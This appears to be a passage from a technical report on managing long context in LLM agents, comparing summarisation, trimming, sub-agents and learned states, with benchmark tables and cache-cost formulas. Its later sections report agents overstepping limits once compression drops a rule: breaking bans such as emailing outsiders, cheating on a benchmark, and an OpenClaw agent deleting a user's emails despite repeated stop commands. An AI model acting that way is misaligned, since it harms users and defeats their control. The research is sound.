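| Kimi-K2 | 18.6% | 16.9% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 3,400 tokens |
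| Qwen3-Max | 27.8% | 37.3% | 32.2% | 36.7% | 5,200 tokens |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 32.6% | 32.0% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 7,000 tokens |

The manager that could edit freely improved every agent, but it needed training to do so. Without training, the same small model lowered the average from 24.2% to 22.0%. The comparison with full history somewhat favours AdaCoM, because the manager was trained on 680 questions from the same benchmark and the agents were not.

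#### What the manager preserved

In successful runs, the manager often kept a short note directly after the user's question. The note listed the question's requirements, which ones remained unconfirmed, useful evidence, current leads, rejected candidates and searches that had found nothing. This helped agents that had accepted an answer meeting only some of the requirements or had given up early. It also helped Kimi, which had repeated itself in 42.6% of its tool calls when given the full history.

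Yi and colleagues report that they did not tell the manager what to record, but their prompt asked it to preserve document numbers and the original task, and to make past actions clear if the agent was repeating itself. The manager learned through training what else to include in the note.

The managers kept more text for agents that scored higher with full history. GLM's manager usually left search results intact and occasionally deleted several at once, while DeepSeek's rewrote or deleted the newest result in almost every turn. Yi and colleagues conclude that stronger agents benefit from detail that would confuse weaker ones. However, they tested only four agents, and two of them, DeepSeek and Kimi, had almost the same starting score.

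#### Using one manager with several agents

The managers often worked with agents they had not trained with. Yi and colleagues paired each of the four managers with eight agents, including four that had played no part in training. Of the 28 new pairings, 23 beat keeping the full history, and the average relative gain over all 28 was 22%.

Transfer worked best between agents with similar starting scores, but there were exceptions. Qwen's manager wrote its notes as a report, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes copied the format and stopped searching. GLM gained little from the other managers because they removed evidence it could have used.

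AdaCoM calls a second model at every step, and its edits break the prompt cache. Yi and colleagues suggest running it every few turns instead. They did not test AdaCoM on coding or with the strongest closed models, where such a small manager might lose too much detail.

### Replacing the history with a state

A program can also do the editing. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a small set of named fields, such as the agent's location and the places it has searched. After each step, a Python program updates them:

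sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here, s is the state, o is the newest observation, a is the previous action, and φ is the program. The agent receives the task and the current state, but not the earlier text.

To find φ, a language model writes a program, compares the agent's runs under it with full-history runs, and revises it to restore whatever information was missing. The search repeatedly alters and combines the best programs. A program counts as sufficient if the agent keeps at least 90% of its full-history success rate:

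J(φ) ≥ 0.9 × J(full history)

J is the success rate on the training tasks. The agent may take different actions, as long as it succeeds about as often.

Chittepu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 254 new tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Over three runs, the model succeeded 81.9% of the time with the state and 80.2% with full history. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −1.8 to +5.3 points, so a large overall loss is unlikely. With only the most recent steps, at about the same number of tokens, the model succeeded 71.9% of the time, so the state's content mattered as well as its length.

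They also hid parts of the state to find out which ones the agent needed. In tasks that required cleaning an object, hiding the record of what was already clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent found the object but kept cleaning it until no steps were left.

The full histories in the main tests averaged only 260 to 561 tokens per call, so these results show that a state can replace a short history but don't show that it solves flooding. On a longer navigation task, the state cut the average input from 3,967 to 218 tokens. Success did not differ significantly, but the test had only 50 episodes.

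For two of the ten task types, the search failed to find a compact state, and its programs kept the last 40 steps instead. Each type needs its own program, and the ten searches used 17.7 million tokens and about 5,900 trial runs. The programs rely on fixed phrases in the simulator's text, so a program written for one flight site would probably fail on another, or on the same site after a redesign.

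### What each approach needs and how it fails

| Approach | Access to the agent's weights | Preparation | Second model during the run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | No | Instructions for delegating | Yes, though it can be the same model | A wrong or incomplete result |
| Focus and CTXAgent | No | A prompt and two tools | No | Forgetting to prune, or pruning too early |
| Context folding | Yes | Reinforcement learning | No | Working too long in the main thread or in one branch |
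| FoldAct | Yes | Reinforcement learning with stored full histories | No | Unstable training |
| AdaCoM | No | Training the manager on runs of the agent | Yes, at every step | Removing detail the agent could use |
| Learned state | No | A program search for each type of task | No | A missing field, or text the program can't read |

Forgetting to fold is the easiest failure to handle, because the harness can measure the history's length and compress it at a fixed threshold. Busch and colleagues keep automatic compression as a fallback for this case. Folding too early is harder to detect. Repeated searches for the same information are one sign, as in the Pylint repair, but an agent that doesn't notice the loss won't search again.

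A branch or sub-agent can also fail to return. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a delegated agent that made 54 calls in a loop. Every call succeeded, so none of the system's error checks stopped it. The loop ended only when a person noticed, though a limit on the number of calls would have stopped it.

The most serious risk is that a sub-agent returns a wrong result, because the main agent no longer has the evidence in its context to catch the error. Suppose a sub-agent reads the fee for a smaller bag and returns "€30" instead of "€45". The main agent would then price flight A at €148 and choose it over flight B at €155, although the user would pay €163. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises that every instruction to a sub-agent state the exact question, the form of the answer, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The instruction could specify the bag's weight and ask for the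 fee, the sentence that states it, and the page's address. The main agent could then spot the wrong bag size without reading the whole page.

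## Choosing a method and a threshold

Most studies of trimming, summarisation and delegation test one method on its own agent and tasks, so their gains can't be compared directly. Xia and colleagues ran seven methods on the same search questions, with the same tools and 100-turn limit.

### Seven methods on the same questions

Three of the methods had the agent summarise its history. One did so when the context reached a set length, one every ten turns, and one whenever a judge model labelled at least half of the last ten turns as struggles. A fourth method, clearing, waited until the context reached a set length and then deleted every tool result except the last. A fifth always kept only the tool results from the latest three turns, and a sixth did the same but also summarised when the context reached a set length. The seventh used sub-agents, following Sun and colleagues' folding design.

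The set length was 32,000 tokens on BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, and 96,000 on BrowseComp-Plus. Xia and colleagues ran each method five times and used tool calls as a rough measure of resource use. The first table shows the BrowseComp results, with Qwen3.5 before the slash and GLM-4.7 after it.

| Method | Correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% / 33.8% | 21.7 / 27.7 | 53.4% / 58.2% | 0% / 0% |
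| Summary at a set length | 46.6% / 49.0% | 57.7 / 62.8 | 2.4% / 1.4% | 38.0% / 41.6% |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% / 44.0% | 53.7 / 65.3 | 1.8% / 0.2% | 38.4% / 48.8% |
| Summary when struggling | 45.8% / 46.8% | 53.4 / 58.6 | 4.6% / 1.6% | 37.0% / 43.4% |
| Clearing | 44.6% / 46.0% | 40.8 / 46.3 | 19.4% / 33.6% | 17.0% / 10.2% |
| Latest results | 43.8% / 42.0% | 40.5 / 50.3 | 33.8% / 39.0% | 4.2% / 5.8% |
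| Latest results and summary | 48.2% / 44.6% | 46.8 / 50.1 | 16.2% / 31.0% | 17.6% / 12.8% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% / 44.0% | 57.4 / 65.8 | 6.4% / 3.8% | 30.4% / 42.6% |

The second table gives accuracy on the other two benchmarks and the average over all three.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | xbench-DeepSearch | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 72.0% / 65.6% | 56.2% / 56.0% | 54.4% / 51.8% |
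| Summary at a set length | 74.5% / 74.4% | 56.8% / 57.8% | 59.3% / 60.4% |
| Summary every ten turns | 76.2% / 73.2% | 59.4% / 57.4% | 60.7% / 58.2% |
| Summary when struggling | 75.5% / 73.7% | 56.6% / 60.4% | 59.3% / 60.3% |
| Clearing | 76.3% / 77.2% | 60.0% / 55.4% | 60.3% / 59.5% |
| Latest results | 78.3% / 80.2% | 58.2% / 57.4% | 60.1% / 59.9% |
| Latest results and summary | 79.3% / 79.1% | 61.2% / 56.8% | 62.9% / 60.2% |
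| Sub-agents | 78.7% / 71.2% | 62.0% / 57.2% | 64.9% / 57.5% |

All seven methods beat full history on average for both models. Summaries almost eliminated inconclusive failures on BrowseComp, but 37% to 49% of the runs that used summaries reached the turn limit without an answer. Both outcomes count as failures in the score, but an unfinished run is easier to handle because a harness can detect it without a judge model, then allow more turns or ask for a best guess.

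Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 but had the lowest average of the seven methods for GLM-4.7. Xia and colleagues conclude that sub-agents suit models with strong agentic ability, while weaker models do better when the harness trims and summarises their context for them. A further test on BrowseComp fits this conclusion, with GLM-5.0 scoring 60.0% with sub-agents, 54.2% with the latest results and summaries, and 44.6% with full history.

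Three models are weak evidence for a general rule, and two of them are close in measured ability. Xia and colleagues ranked the models by their full-history scores, where Qwen3.5 leads GLM-4.7 by only 2.6 points on average and 1.2 on BrowseComp. Yet sub-agents added 19 points to Qwen3.5's BrowseComp score and 10 to GLM-4.7's. Skill at delegating may matter more than general ability, and a builder can measure it by trying sub-agents on a few dozen tasks. The choice of method also matters less for GLM-4.7, whose seven averages all lie within three points of each other.

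The ranking of the simpler methods also changes between models. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on 200 BrowseComp questions, with a limit of 400 turns.

| Model | Full history | Discard-all | Last five turns | Summary | AgentSwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
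| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 60.5% |

In AgentSwing, when the history reaches the threshold, the harness shortens it in all three ways, continues each version for a few turns, and has the model pick the most promising. This beat every fixed method on BrowseComp, but it requires generating three continuations each time and discarding two. On Humanity's Last Exam, the fixed methods changed scores by between −0.6 and +3.3 points, so the choice among them matters mainly on long searches.

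### What a threshold changes

Xia and colleagues also varied the threshold for three of the methods, using Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The ± figures for correct answers are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | Threshold in tokens | Correct | Tool calls | Inconclusive failures | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 32,000 | 46.6 ± 0.9% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Summary | 48,000 | 45.2 ± 5.2% | 50.6 | 7.2% | 26.4% |
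| Summary | 64,000 | 45.0 ± 2.9% | 41.7 | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Clearing | 32,000 | 44.6 ± 3.8% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Clearing | 48,000 | 43.4 ± 3.2% | 35.1 | 34.6% | 3.0% |
| Clearing | 64,000 | 41.8 ± 3.3% | 29.8 | 41.2% | 1.8% |
| Latest results and summary | 32,000 | 48.2 ± 3.6% | 46.8 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| Latest results and summary | 48,000 | 45.2 ± 3.0% | 40.2 | 30.2% | 5.0% |
| Latest results and summary | 64,000 | 44.2 ± 2.3% | 40.4 | 34.2% | 3.4% |

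Lowering the summary threshold from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens added 16 tool calls per question (38%). Inconclusive failures fell by 18 points, but unfinished runs rose by 22 points, and accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. The largest accuracy gain was 4.0 points, for the method that uses the latest results with summaries, and even that is not statistically significant with five runs per setting. All three methods scored highest at 32,000 tokens, so a low threshold may improve accuracy slightly, but its only clear effects are on the number of tool calls and the way runs fail.

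The turn limit partly determines this result. An agent that summarises early keeps searching, and 100 turns may be too few for it to finish. Feng and colleagues separate the two parts of success with a simple identity:

success rate = η × ρ

Here η is the share of runs that end with an answer before reaching the limits, and ρ is the share of those answers that are correct. If admitting defeat counts as an answer, Qwen3.5 with full history had η = 100% and ρ = 35.0%, so 35.0% of all runs ended with a correct answer. With summaries at 32,000 tokens, η fell to 62.0% and ρ rose to 75.2%, which raised the share of all runs with a correct answer to 46.6%. More turns could raise η, but the remaining questions are probably harder and their answers less reliable.

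With discard-all, every reset gives the agent another chance to finish. If each of N segments had the same independent chance η₁ of reaching an answer, then

η = 1 − (1 − η₁)ᴺ

If segments were independent, a 30% chance of success in each would give an 83% chance of at least one success in five. Independence is doubtful here, as it is in Yang's model of retries, because a hard question is hard in every segment.

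Other search agents use quite different thresholds. *GLM-5* (2026) keeps only recent tool results and discards everything at 32,000 tokens, a figure its developers chose by parameter search. They also found that the number of recent results kept made no difference. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes summarising at 80,000 tokens and raising the threshold for discarding as a run goes on, so that harder questions get more steps. *DeepSeek-V3.2* waits until 80% of a 128,000-token window is full. All these models date from no later than early 2026, so a builder using a model with a million-token window should test much higher thresholds as well.

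### Whether the methods only buy more search

Xia and colleagues see shortening the history as a way to use more computation on a question. The tool-call counts partly support this view, since every method increased the number of calls for both models on all three benchmarks.

But the number of calls doesn't predict the score well. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3.5 made 68.8 calls per question with summaries at a set length and answered 74.5% correctly. With clearing, it made 21.0 calls and answered 76.3% correctly. On BrowseComp, sub-agents and summaries at a set length used almost the same number of calls, but sub-agents scored 7.4 points higher. The score must also depend on what the agent retains between searches and whether it finishes.

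Feng and colleagues found signs that short histories also make answers more reliable. They varied the threshold for discard-all with GPT-OSS-120B and Tongyi-DeepResearch, and compared accuracy only on questions that the agent had finished at every threshold, which removes the advantage of skipping hard questions. Accuracy fell steadily as the threshold rose. Another selection effect remains, because a low threshold cuts off long attempts on any question, including those that would have ended in a doubtful answer.

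### Several full-history attempts

If the benefit came only from extra search, the plain agent should do as well with the same number of tool calls. Xia and colleagues had found that asking it to continue barely helps, so it got several separate attempts instead.

They ran the full-history agent eight times on each question. A judge model, which was not given the right answer, labelled how each attempt ended, and the harness removed those labelled as giving up or unsure. It then took a majority vote among the remaining attempts, or among all eight if none remained. The last column shows the average number of calls per attempt multiplied by eight.

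| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Vote of eight | Vote after removing unsure answers | Tool calls for eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp | 35.0% | 52.7% | 62.3% | 174 |
| Qwen3.5, BrowseComp-Plus | 72.0% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 118 |
| Qwen3.5, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.2% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 100 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 52.3% | 56.3% | 222 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-Plus | 65.6% | 79.3% | 81.8% | 124 |
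| GLM-4.7, xbench-DeepSearch | 56.0% | 60.3% | 61.6% | 142 |

The methods that shorten the history can use the same vote. For Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, eight full-history attempts use about as many calls as three attempts with sub-agents. With equal numbers of calls, the best shortening method still outperformed full-history attempts on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. This is the best evidence that the benefit of shortening the history doesn't come only from extra search.

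On xbench-DeepSearch, the plain agent matched or beat every alternative. Only 17% to 20% of its single attempts ended inconclusively, so the other methods had fewer of these to fix. Removing unsure answers also helped less, because the agent gave most of its wrong answers confidently. Qwen3.5's confident answers were right 98% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, 78% on BrowseComp and 69% on xbench-DeepSearch.

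A builder can therefore start by sorting the plain agent's failures by how they end. If the agent mostly gives up or sounds unsure, shortening the history is worth testing. If it mostly gives confident wrong answers, running several full attempts may work as well, without changes to the harness.

Running separate attempts in parallel saves time but rarely money. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that discard-all took far fewer steps than running several attempts in parallel and picking the shortest, and scored about as well. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), four parallel copies of an agent that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions found good ones sooner than a single copy did, but there was no clear difference at equal spending.

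*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that parallel attempts help only when each has enough budget to make progress. Newer models gained less from them on all five benchmarks studied. Parallel attempts are also unsuitable when actions have lasting effects, since eight agents each trying to book flight B could buy eight tickets.

### When deleting text saves money

The number of tool calls is an imperfect measure of cost, because a call with a long history costs more than one with a short history. Shortening the history makes later calls cheaper, but it also breaks the prompt cache.

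Suppose the harness removes D tokens, and S tokens that it keeps come after them. The provider has to process those S tokens again once, at the full price. If cached input costs a fraction r of fresh input, this adds (1 − r)S to the bill, measured in fresh tokens. Each call then saves rD, because it no longer rereads the deleted text. The edit has paid for itself after n calls, counting the first call with the shortened history, where

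n = (1 − r)/r × S/D

With r = 0.1, this is 9S/D. If the harness removes 80,000 tokens that come before 40,000 retained ones, it breaks even after 4.5 calls and saves money from the fifth call.

If writing to the cache costs w times the price of fresh input, the formula becomes

n = (w − r)/r × S/D

Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's *Flagship models* page both price the shortest-lived cache write at 1.25 times fresh input. The discount on cached reads varies more. The table applies both formulas to the same 80,000 and 40,000 tokens, with prices per million tokens. The write price for Fable 5.2 assumes Anthropic's standard multiplier.

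| Model | Fresh input | Cached read | Cache write | Calls to pay off, no write fee | Calls to pay off, with write fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $12.50 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $2.50 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $10 | 19.5 | 24.5 |

The one-tenth ratio still holds for Astra, but with Fable 5.2 the same edit takes about four times as many calls to pay off. Cheaper cached reads weaken the financial case for deleting anything. Longer-lived caches weaken it further, because Anthropic charges twice the fresh price for a one-hour cache write and OpenAI charges 2.5 times the fresh price for a twelve-hour one.

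By the same formula, sliding windows can cost more than they save. If each turn deletes 5,000 tokens in front of 40,000 retained ones, each edit takes 72 calls to recover its cost, even without a write fee, and the next edit comes one turn later. One large cut is much cheaper than repeated small ones. Deleting text at the very end of the history, such as the three failed sign-ins, costs almost nothing.

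A builder can rearrange the formula to set the minimum number of tokens to clear. With 40,000 retained tokens and 20 calls left, an edit has to remove at least 23,000 tokens to pay for itself on Astra and at least 98,000 on Fable 5.2. Shortening the history is cheapest when the cache has already expired during a pause, because the provider must then process everything again anyway.

A summary adds the cost of writing it. In the hotel example, the harness replaced 135,000 tokens with about 500 and kept 15,000 recent ones. If Astra reads the old text at the fresh price to write the summary, summarizing costs about $1.55 in total and saves $0.13 per call, so it pays off on the twelfth call. If the summary request can use the cached history, it pays off on the third call. GPT-6 Luna charges $0.10 per million tokens, so having Luna write the summary would pay off on the second call, provided the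 summary is good enough. These figures exclude any reasoning the model writes before the summary.

Price increases at set context lengths can matter more than the other considerations. OpenAI charges a higher rate above 272,000 tokens, so on Astra 280,000 cached tokens cost $0.56 per call, while 270,000 cost $0.27. Claude Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive above 100,000 tokens. A threshold just below the length where the price rises is a sensible default unless there is another reason to set it lower.

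*AgentDiscover* bases its threshold directly on cost. The agent resets when carrying the long cached history costs more than the input for a fresh start, or when it notices it has stalled. In one run, every improvement came right after a reset.

### A starting point for each kind of task

The search results support shortening the history on long, read-only tasks, but they don't carry over to tasks that depend on exact values or the current state of an account. On AppWorld, for instance, compression usually lowered the success rate. The table combines these findings with those on trimming and summarisation, and gives a first choice to test against keeping the full history.

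| Task | Strong model | Weaker model | If money is the tighter limit | If time is the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long search of public pages. The agent can fetch pages again, and exact state matters little. | Sub-agents, if the model delegates well in a trial | Latest results, with a summary at a tested threshold | Latest results only, cleared in large batches | Several full-history attempts at once, with unsure answers removed |
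| Short search with few unsure endings. The agent can fetch pages again. | Full history | Full history | One attempt | Several attempts at once |
| Software repair. The agent can reread files, but exact errors and edits matter. | Full history up to a price step, then placeholders for old results | Placeholders for old results, with the number kept tuned to the harness | One large cut when enough calls remain to repay it | Several attempts, each with its own copy of the files |
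| Booking or account work. The agent may be unable to fetch confirmations again, and exact state matters. | Full history for as long as it fits | Full history, plus a list of exact values that the harness copies | Remove only public pages, in one large cut | One attempt, since parallel ones could repeat a payment |

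## Checking that compression has not removed something needed

If a summary leaves out the price of flight B, the agent will probably notice the gap and open the page again. But the agent won't notice that the instruction not to pay in advance without asking is missing, and the payment will go through without an error. A tester can therefore find many lost facts by watching for repeated steps, but has to check for lost prohibitions directly.

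### Why one run per task is not enough

AppWorld is well suited to studying lost facts because its simulated apps keep their data, so an agent can query them again for anything that drops out of its history. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* used 147 AppWorld tasks to compare two ways of staying within a token budget. In one, the agent's own model, MiniMax-M3, summarised older turns using the prompt from OpenClaw. In the other, the harness dropped the oldest turns. At budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, dropping turns worked as well as summarising or slightly better. Summarising did better only at the tightest budget, below 4,000 tokens, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks, compared with 42.2% when turns were dropped. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

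The tie at moderate budgets may depend on the tasks. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks in the same study, with a budget of 4,096 tokens, the agent solved 71.4% with OpenClaw's summaries and 63.7% when the harness dropped old turns.

Compression also made the agent less consistent. The researchers ran each of the 168 tasks twice. The agent solved 17% of the tasks in only one of the two runs when it had the full history, and 24% when it had OpenClaw's summaries. Running each task only once can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same fifth of its tasks from one that fails every task a fifth of the time.

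Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. The researchers returned to the last decision of each compressed run and sampled the next action ten times. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history and 77.2% when the harness had dropped the oldest turns.

Another test measured how much the agent's choice of next action differed from its choice with the full history, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the harness kept the newest turns word for word, 0.233 when it replaced them with a summary and 0.289 when it left them out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about 40% of the influence of the turns it covered.

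### Two continuations from one saved state

A failed run may contain several summaries, and the agent might have failed without any of them. To isolate the effect of one summary, the researchers ran a paired test, similar to the saved-state restarts for diagnosing flooding. They continued the run from the moment of compression several times with the raw history (the previous summary and all the turns since) and several times with the new summary and the latest turn. They counted the actions that the app rejected and the calls that exactly repeated an earlier one in each continuation.

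If G is the number of blocked or repeated actions in a continuation, the cost of the summary is

ΔG = average G with the summary − average G with the raw history

An agent makes some of these mistakes even with the raw history, so the second term subtracts them. If the agent averages 0.4 mistakes over five actions with the raw history and 1.1 with the summary, the summary has added 0.7.

The researchers ran the test on 590 compressions, with 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. The first action after a summary was blocked about 11 percentage points more often than with the raw history. Exact repeats rose by 3 points at the first action and by more at the second. This suggests agents first ran into errors and then went back for the information they had lost.

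A follow-up by Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, ran the continuations to the end of the task, nine for each version of the history. Of 197 compressions, 151 made the rest of the run longer, though only 12 added more than five steps. Eleven lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points.

The outcome of a run was a poor guide to the quality of its summaries. In failed runs, 43 of 67 compressions left the success rate unchanged. In successful runs, 27 of 130 lowered it. Some of the smaller changes are probably chance, since each rate comes from nine continuations, but a tester who reads only the summaries from failed runs will miss harmful ones. Min and colleagues also prove that the losses add up:

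success with compression − success with full history = −E[H₁ + H₂ + …]

Each H is the drop in success that one compression causes if no others follow it, and E is the average over runs. Fixing the few worst summaries can therefore recover much of the total loss.

### TRACE: improving the summary prompt

Like ACON, TRACE rewrites the summarising instructions, but it learns from the paired test instead of from whole runs. It starts with 12 compressions that led to different kinds of blocked action. The model writes three summaries for each, and TRACE keeps the ones that score best and worst on the test. A model then reads the 12 pairs and writes five new prompts. The pairs show which summary did better but not what went wrong afterwards, so the model can't simply add a rule for each error. The final prompt is the one that solves the most development tasks in both of two runs.

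The model that writes the prompts also reads the agent's instructions. In early trials, when it did not see them, it added a rule that variables do not survive between sessions, which contradicted the instruction that the agent could reuse variables.

The table gives results for the 168 test tasks. The researchers tuned the prompt with MiniMax-M3 and then gave it unchanged to Kimi-K2.7-Code.

| What the agent received | MiniMax-M3: average | MiniMax-M3: solved in both runs | Kimi-K2.7-Code: average | Kimi-K2.7-Code: solved in both runs |
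|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Recent turns only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Summaries, ACON's prompt | 62.5% | 44.6% | 40.2% | 27.4% |
| Summaries, TRACE's prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

With MiniMax-M3, TRACE recovered 5.7 of the 14.3 points that the best existing method had lost. With Kimi, it scored slightly above the full history, but the difference was only about three tasks and could be chance. On hard tasks it still scored below the full history (72.2% against 77.8%). Its lead over the other prompts is far too large to be chance.

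The researchers reused the prompt with a new model, but in the same environment. The prompt names AppWorld's functions and explains how AppWorld's logins work, so some of the gain comes from facts about AppWorld. A builder with a different set of tools would have to repeat the tuning. The researchers also acknowledge that counting blocked and repeated actions may miss silent errors. For example, if a summary changed the recipient of a payment, the call would succeed and the test would not count the error.

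### Summaries that add things

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, looked for unsupported statements by having a judge model search for the source of 26,881 entries from OpenClaw summaries, either in a tool result or in the previous summary. The judge found no source for 3.4% of identifiers, such as names and numbers, compared with 67.7% of open to-dos. These shares are upper limits, because the judge tends to miss sources that exist.

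Summary entries without a source are usually correct. But Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. The tool results supported only four of those entries. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a to-do to send the list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

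Deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, but it sometimes removed a useful entry. In one task it deleted a correct note about who should receive a message, and MiniMax-M3 failed two of its three runs.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) checks a summary against what the agent does next. The agent keeps working from the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then tests whether the summary contains the plans and facts that the agent used in the meantime, and has the summary corrected if any are missing. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points over ordinary summarising. The check works because most errors appear quickly. In web searches, all the first visible errors appeared within two steps of the summary, and in coding 88% appeared within three.

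Omissions caused about 90% of the failures in these tests, whereas most failures in Min and Chen's tests followed something the summary had added or changed. The tasks may explain the difference. AppWorld agents can query lost data again and always see the original instruction, so omissions do less damage there. In one of the web searches, the summary dropped the right candidate from a list of three, and the agent never went back to it.

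Slipstream can't catch the loss of a rule that first matters fifty steps later.

### How often instructions disappear

Benchmark scores can stay the same even when a summary drops the task's rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested this on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from scratch. The rules forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. Although the summarising prompt asked for constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

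Task scores did not reveal that compression had removed rules. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when Salle and colleagues lowered the compression threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens, which caused many more compressions. Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compression, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

The same study examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before the context was compressed. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from the code what it is building, but it cannot recover a prohibition from the files.

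In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They inserted one instruction at the start of each history of about 100,000 tokens, and it survived compression only 17% of the time on average. Wording the instruction more strictly, repeating it and placing it later all helped, but none made it survive reliably. With histories of 10,000 tokens, it survived about 90% of the time in the most favourable setting.

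The 17% probably overstates the loss for a strong agent on a single task. Most of the summarisers were small open models, and two of the three kinds of history were separate conversations joined together, where an early instruction can easily look out of date. But in a test of 126 constraints that people had written into real software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6%.

### What agents do without the rule

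Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compression, they broke the rules in 30% of cases. Three judge models checked whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries. The tested models never broke the rule in the 18 cases where it had survived, but did so in 40% of the other 63. Removing the rule from a summary by hand led GLM-5.1 to break it 60% of the time, and putting it back reduced this to zero, which shows that the missing rule caused the violations.

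Compression raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one company, but by only 6 for general safety norms, because models often refuse to do things like wiping a production database even without a rule. The choice of model to write the summaries affected violations more than the choice of model to act on them. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's.

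Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% figure applies to aggressive compression. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. Fewer rules survived repeated compression, and the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that rewriting causes these losses and shortening does not. It cites Lindenbauer and colleagues' software-repair experiment, in which placeholders worked as well as summaries. But that experiment counted repaired bugs, and both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping only the last five turns lost almost every rule placed at the start, although nothing was rewritten. Any method that can remove the message containing a rule therefore puts that rule at risk.

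### Two documented cases

The best-known incident happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her post, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compression, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that she told her followers she had to run to the computer to stop it.

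Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, says it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

The claim about the cause rests on Yue's own diagnosis. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find but might have missed one. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why the later messages failed to stop the agent.

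The mechanism she described is plausible because Wang and colleagues reproduced it. They gave gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted emails without permission before compression, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compression, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

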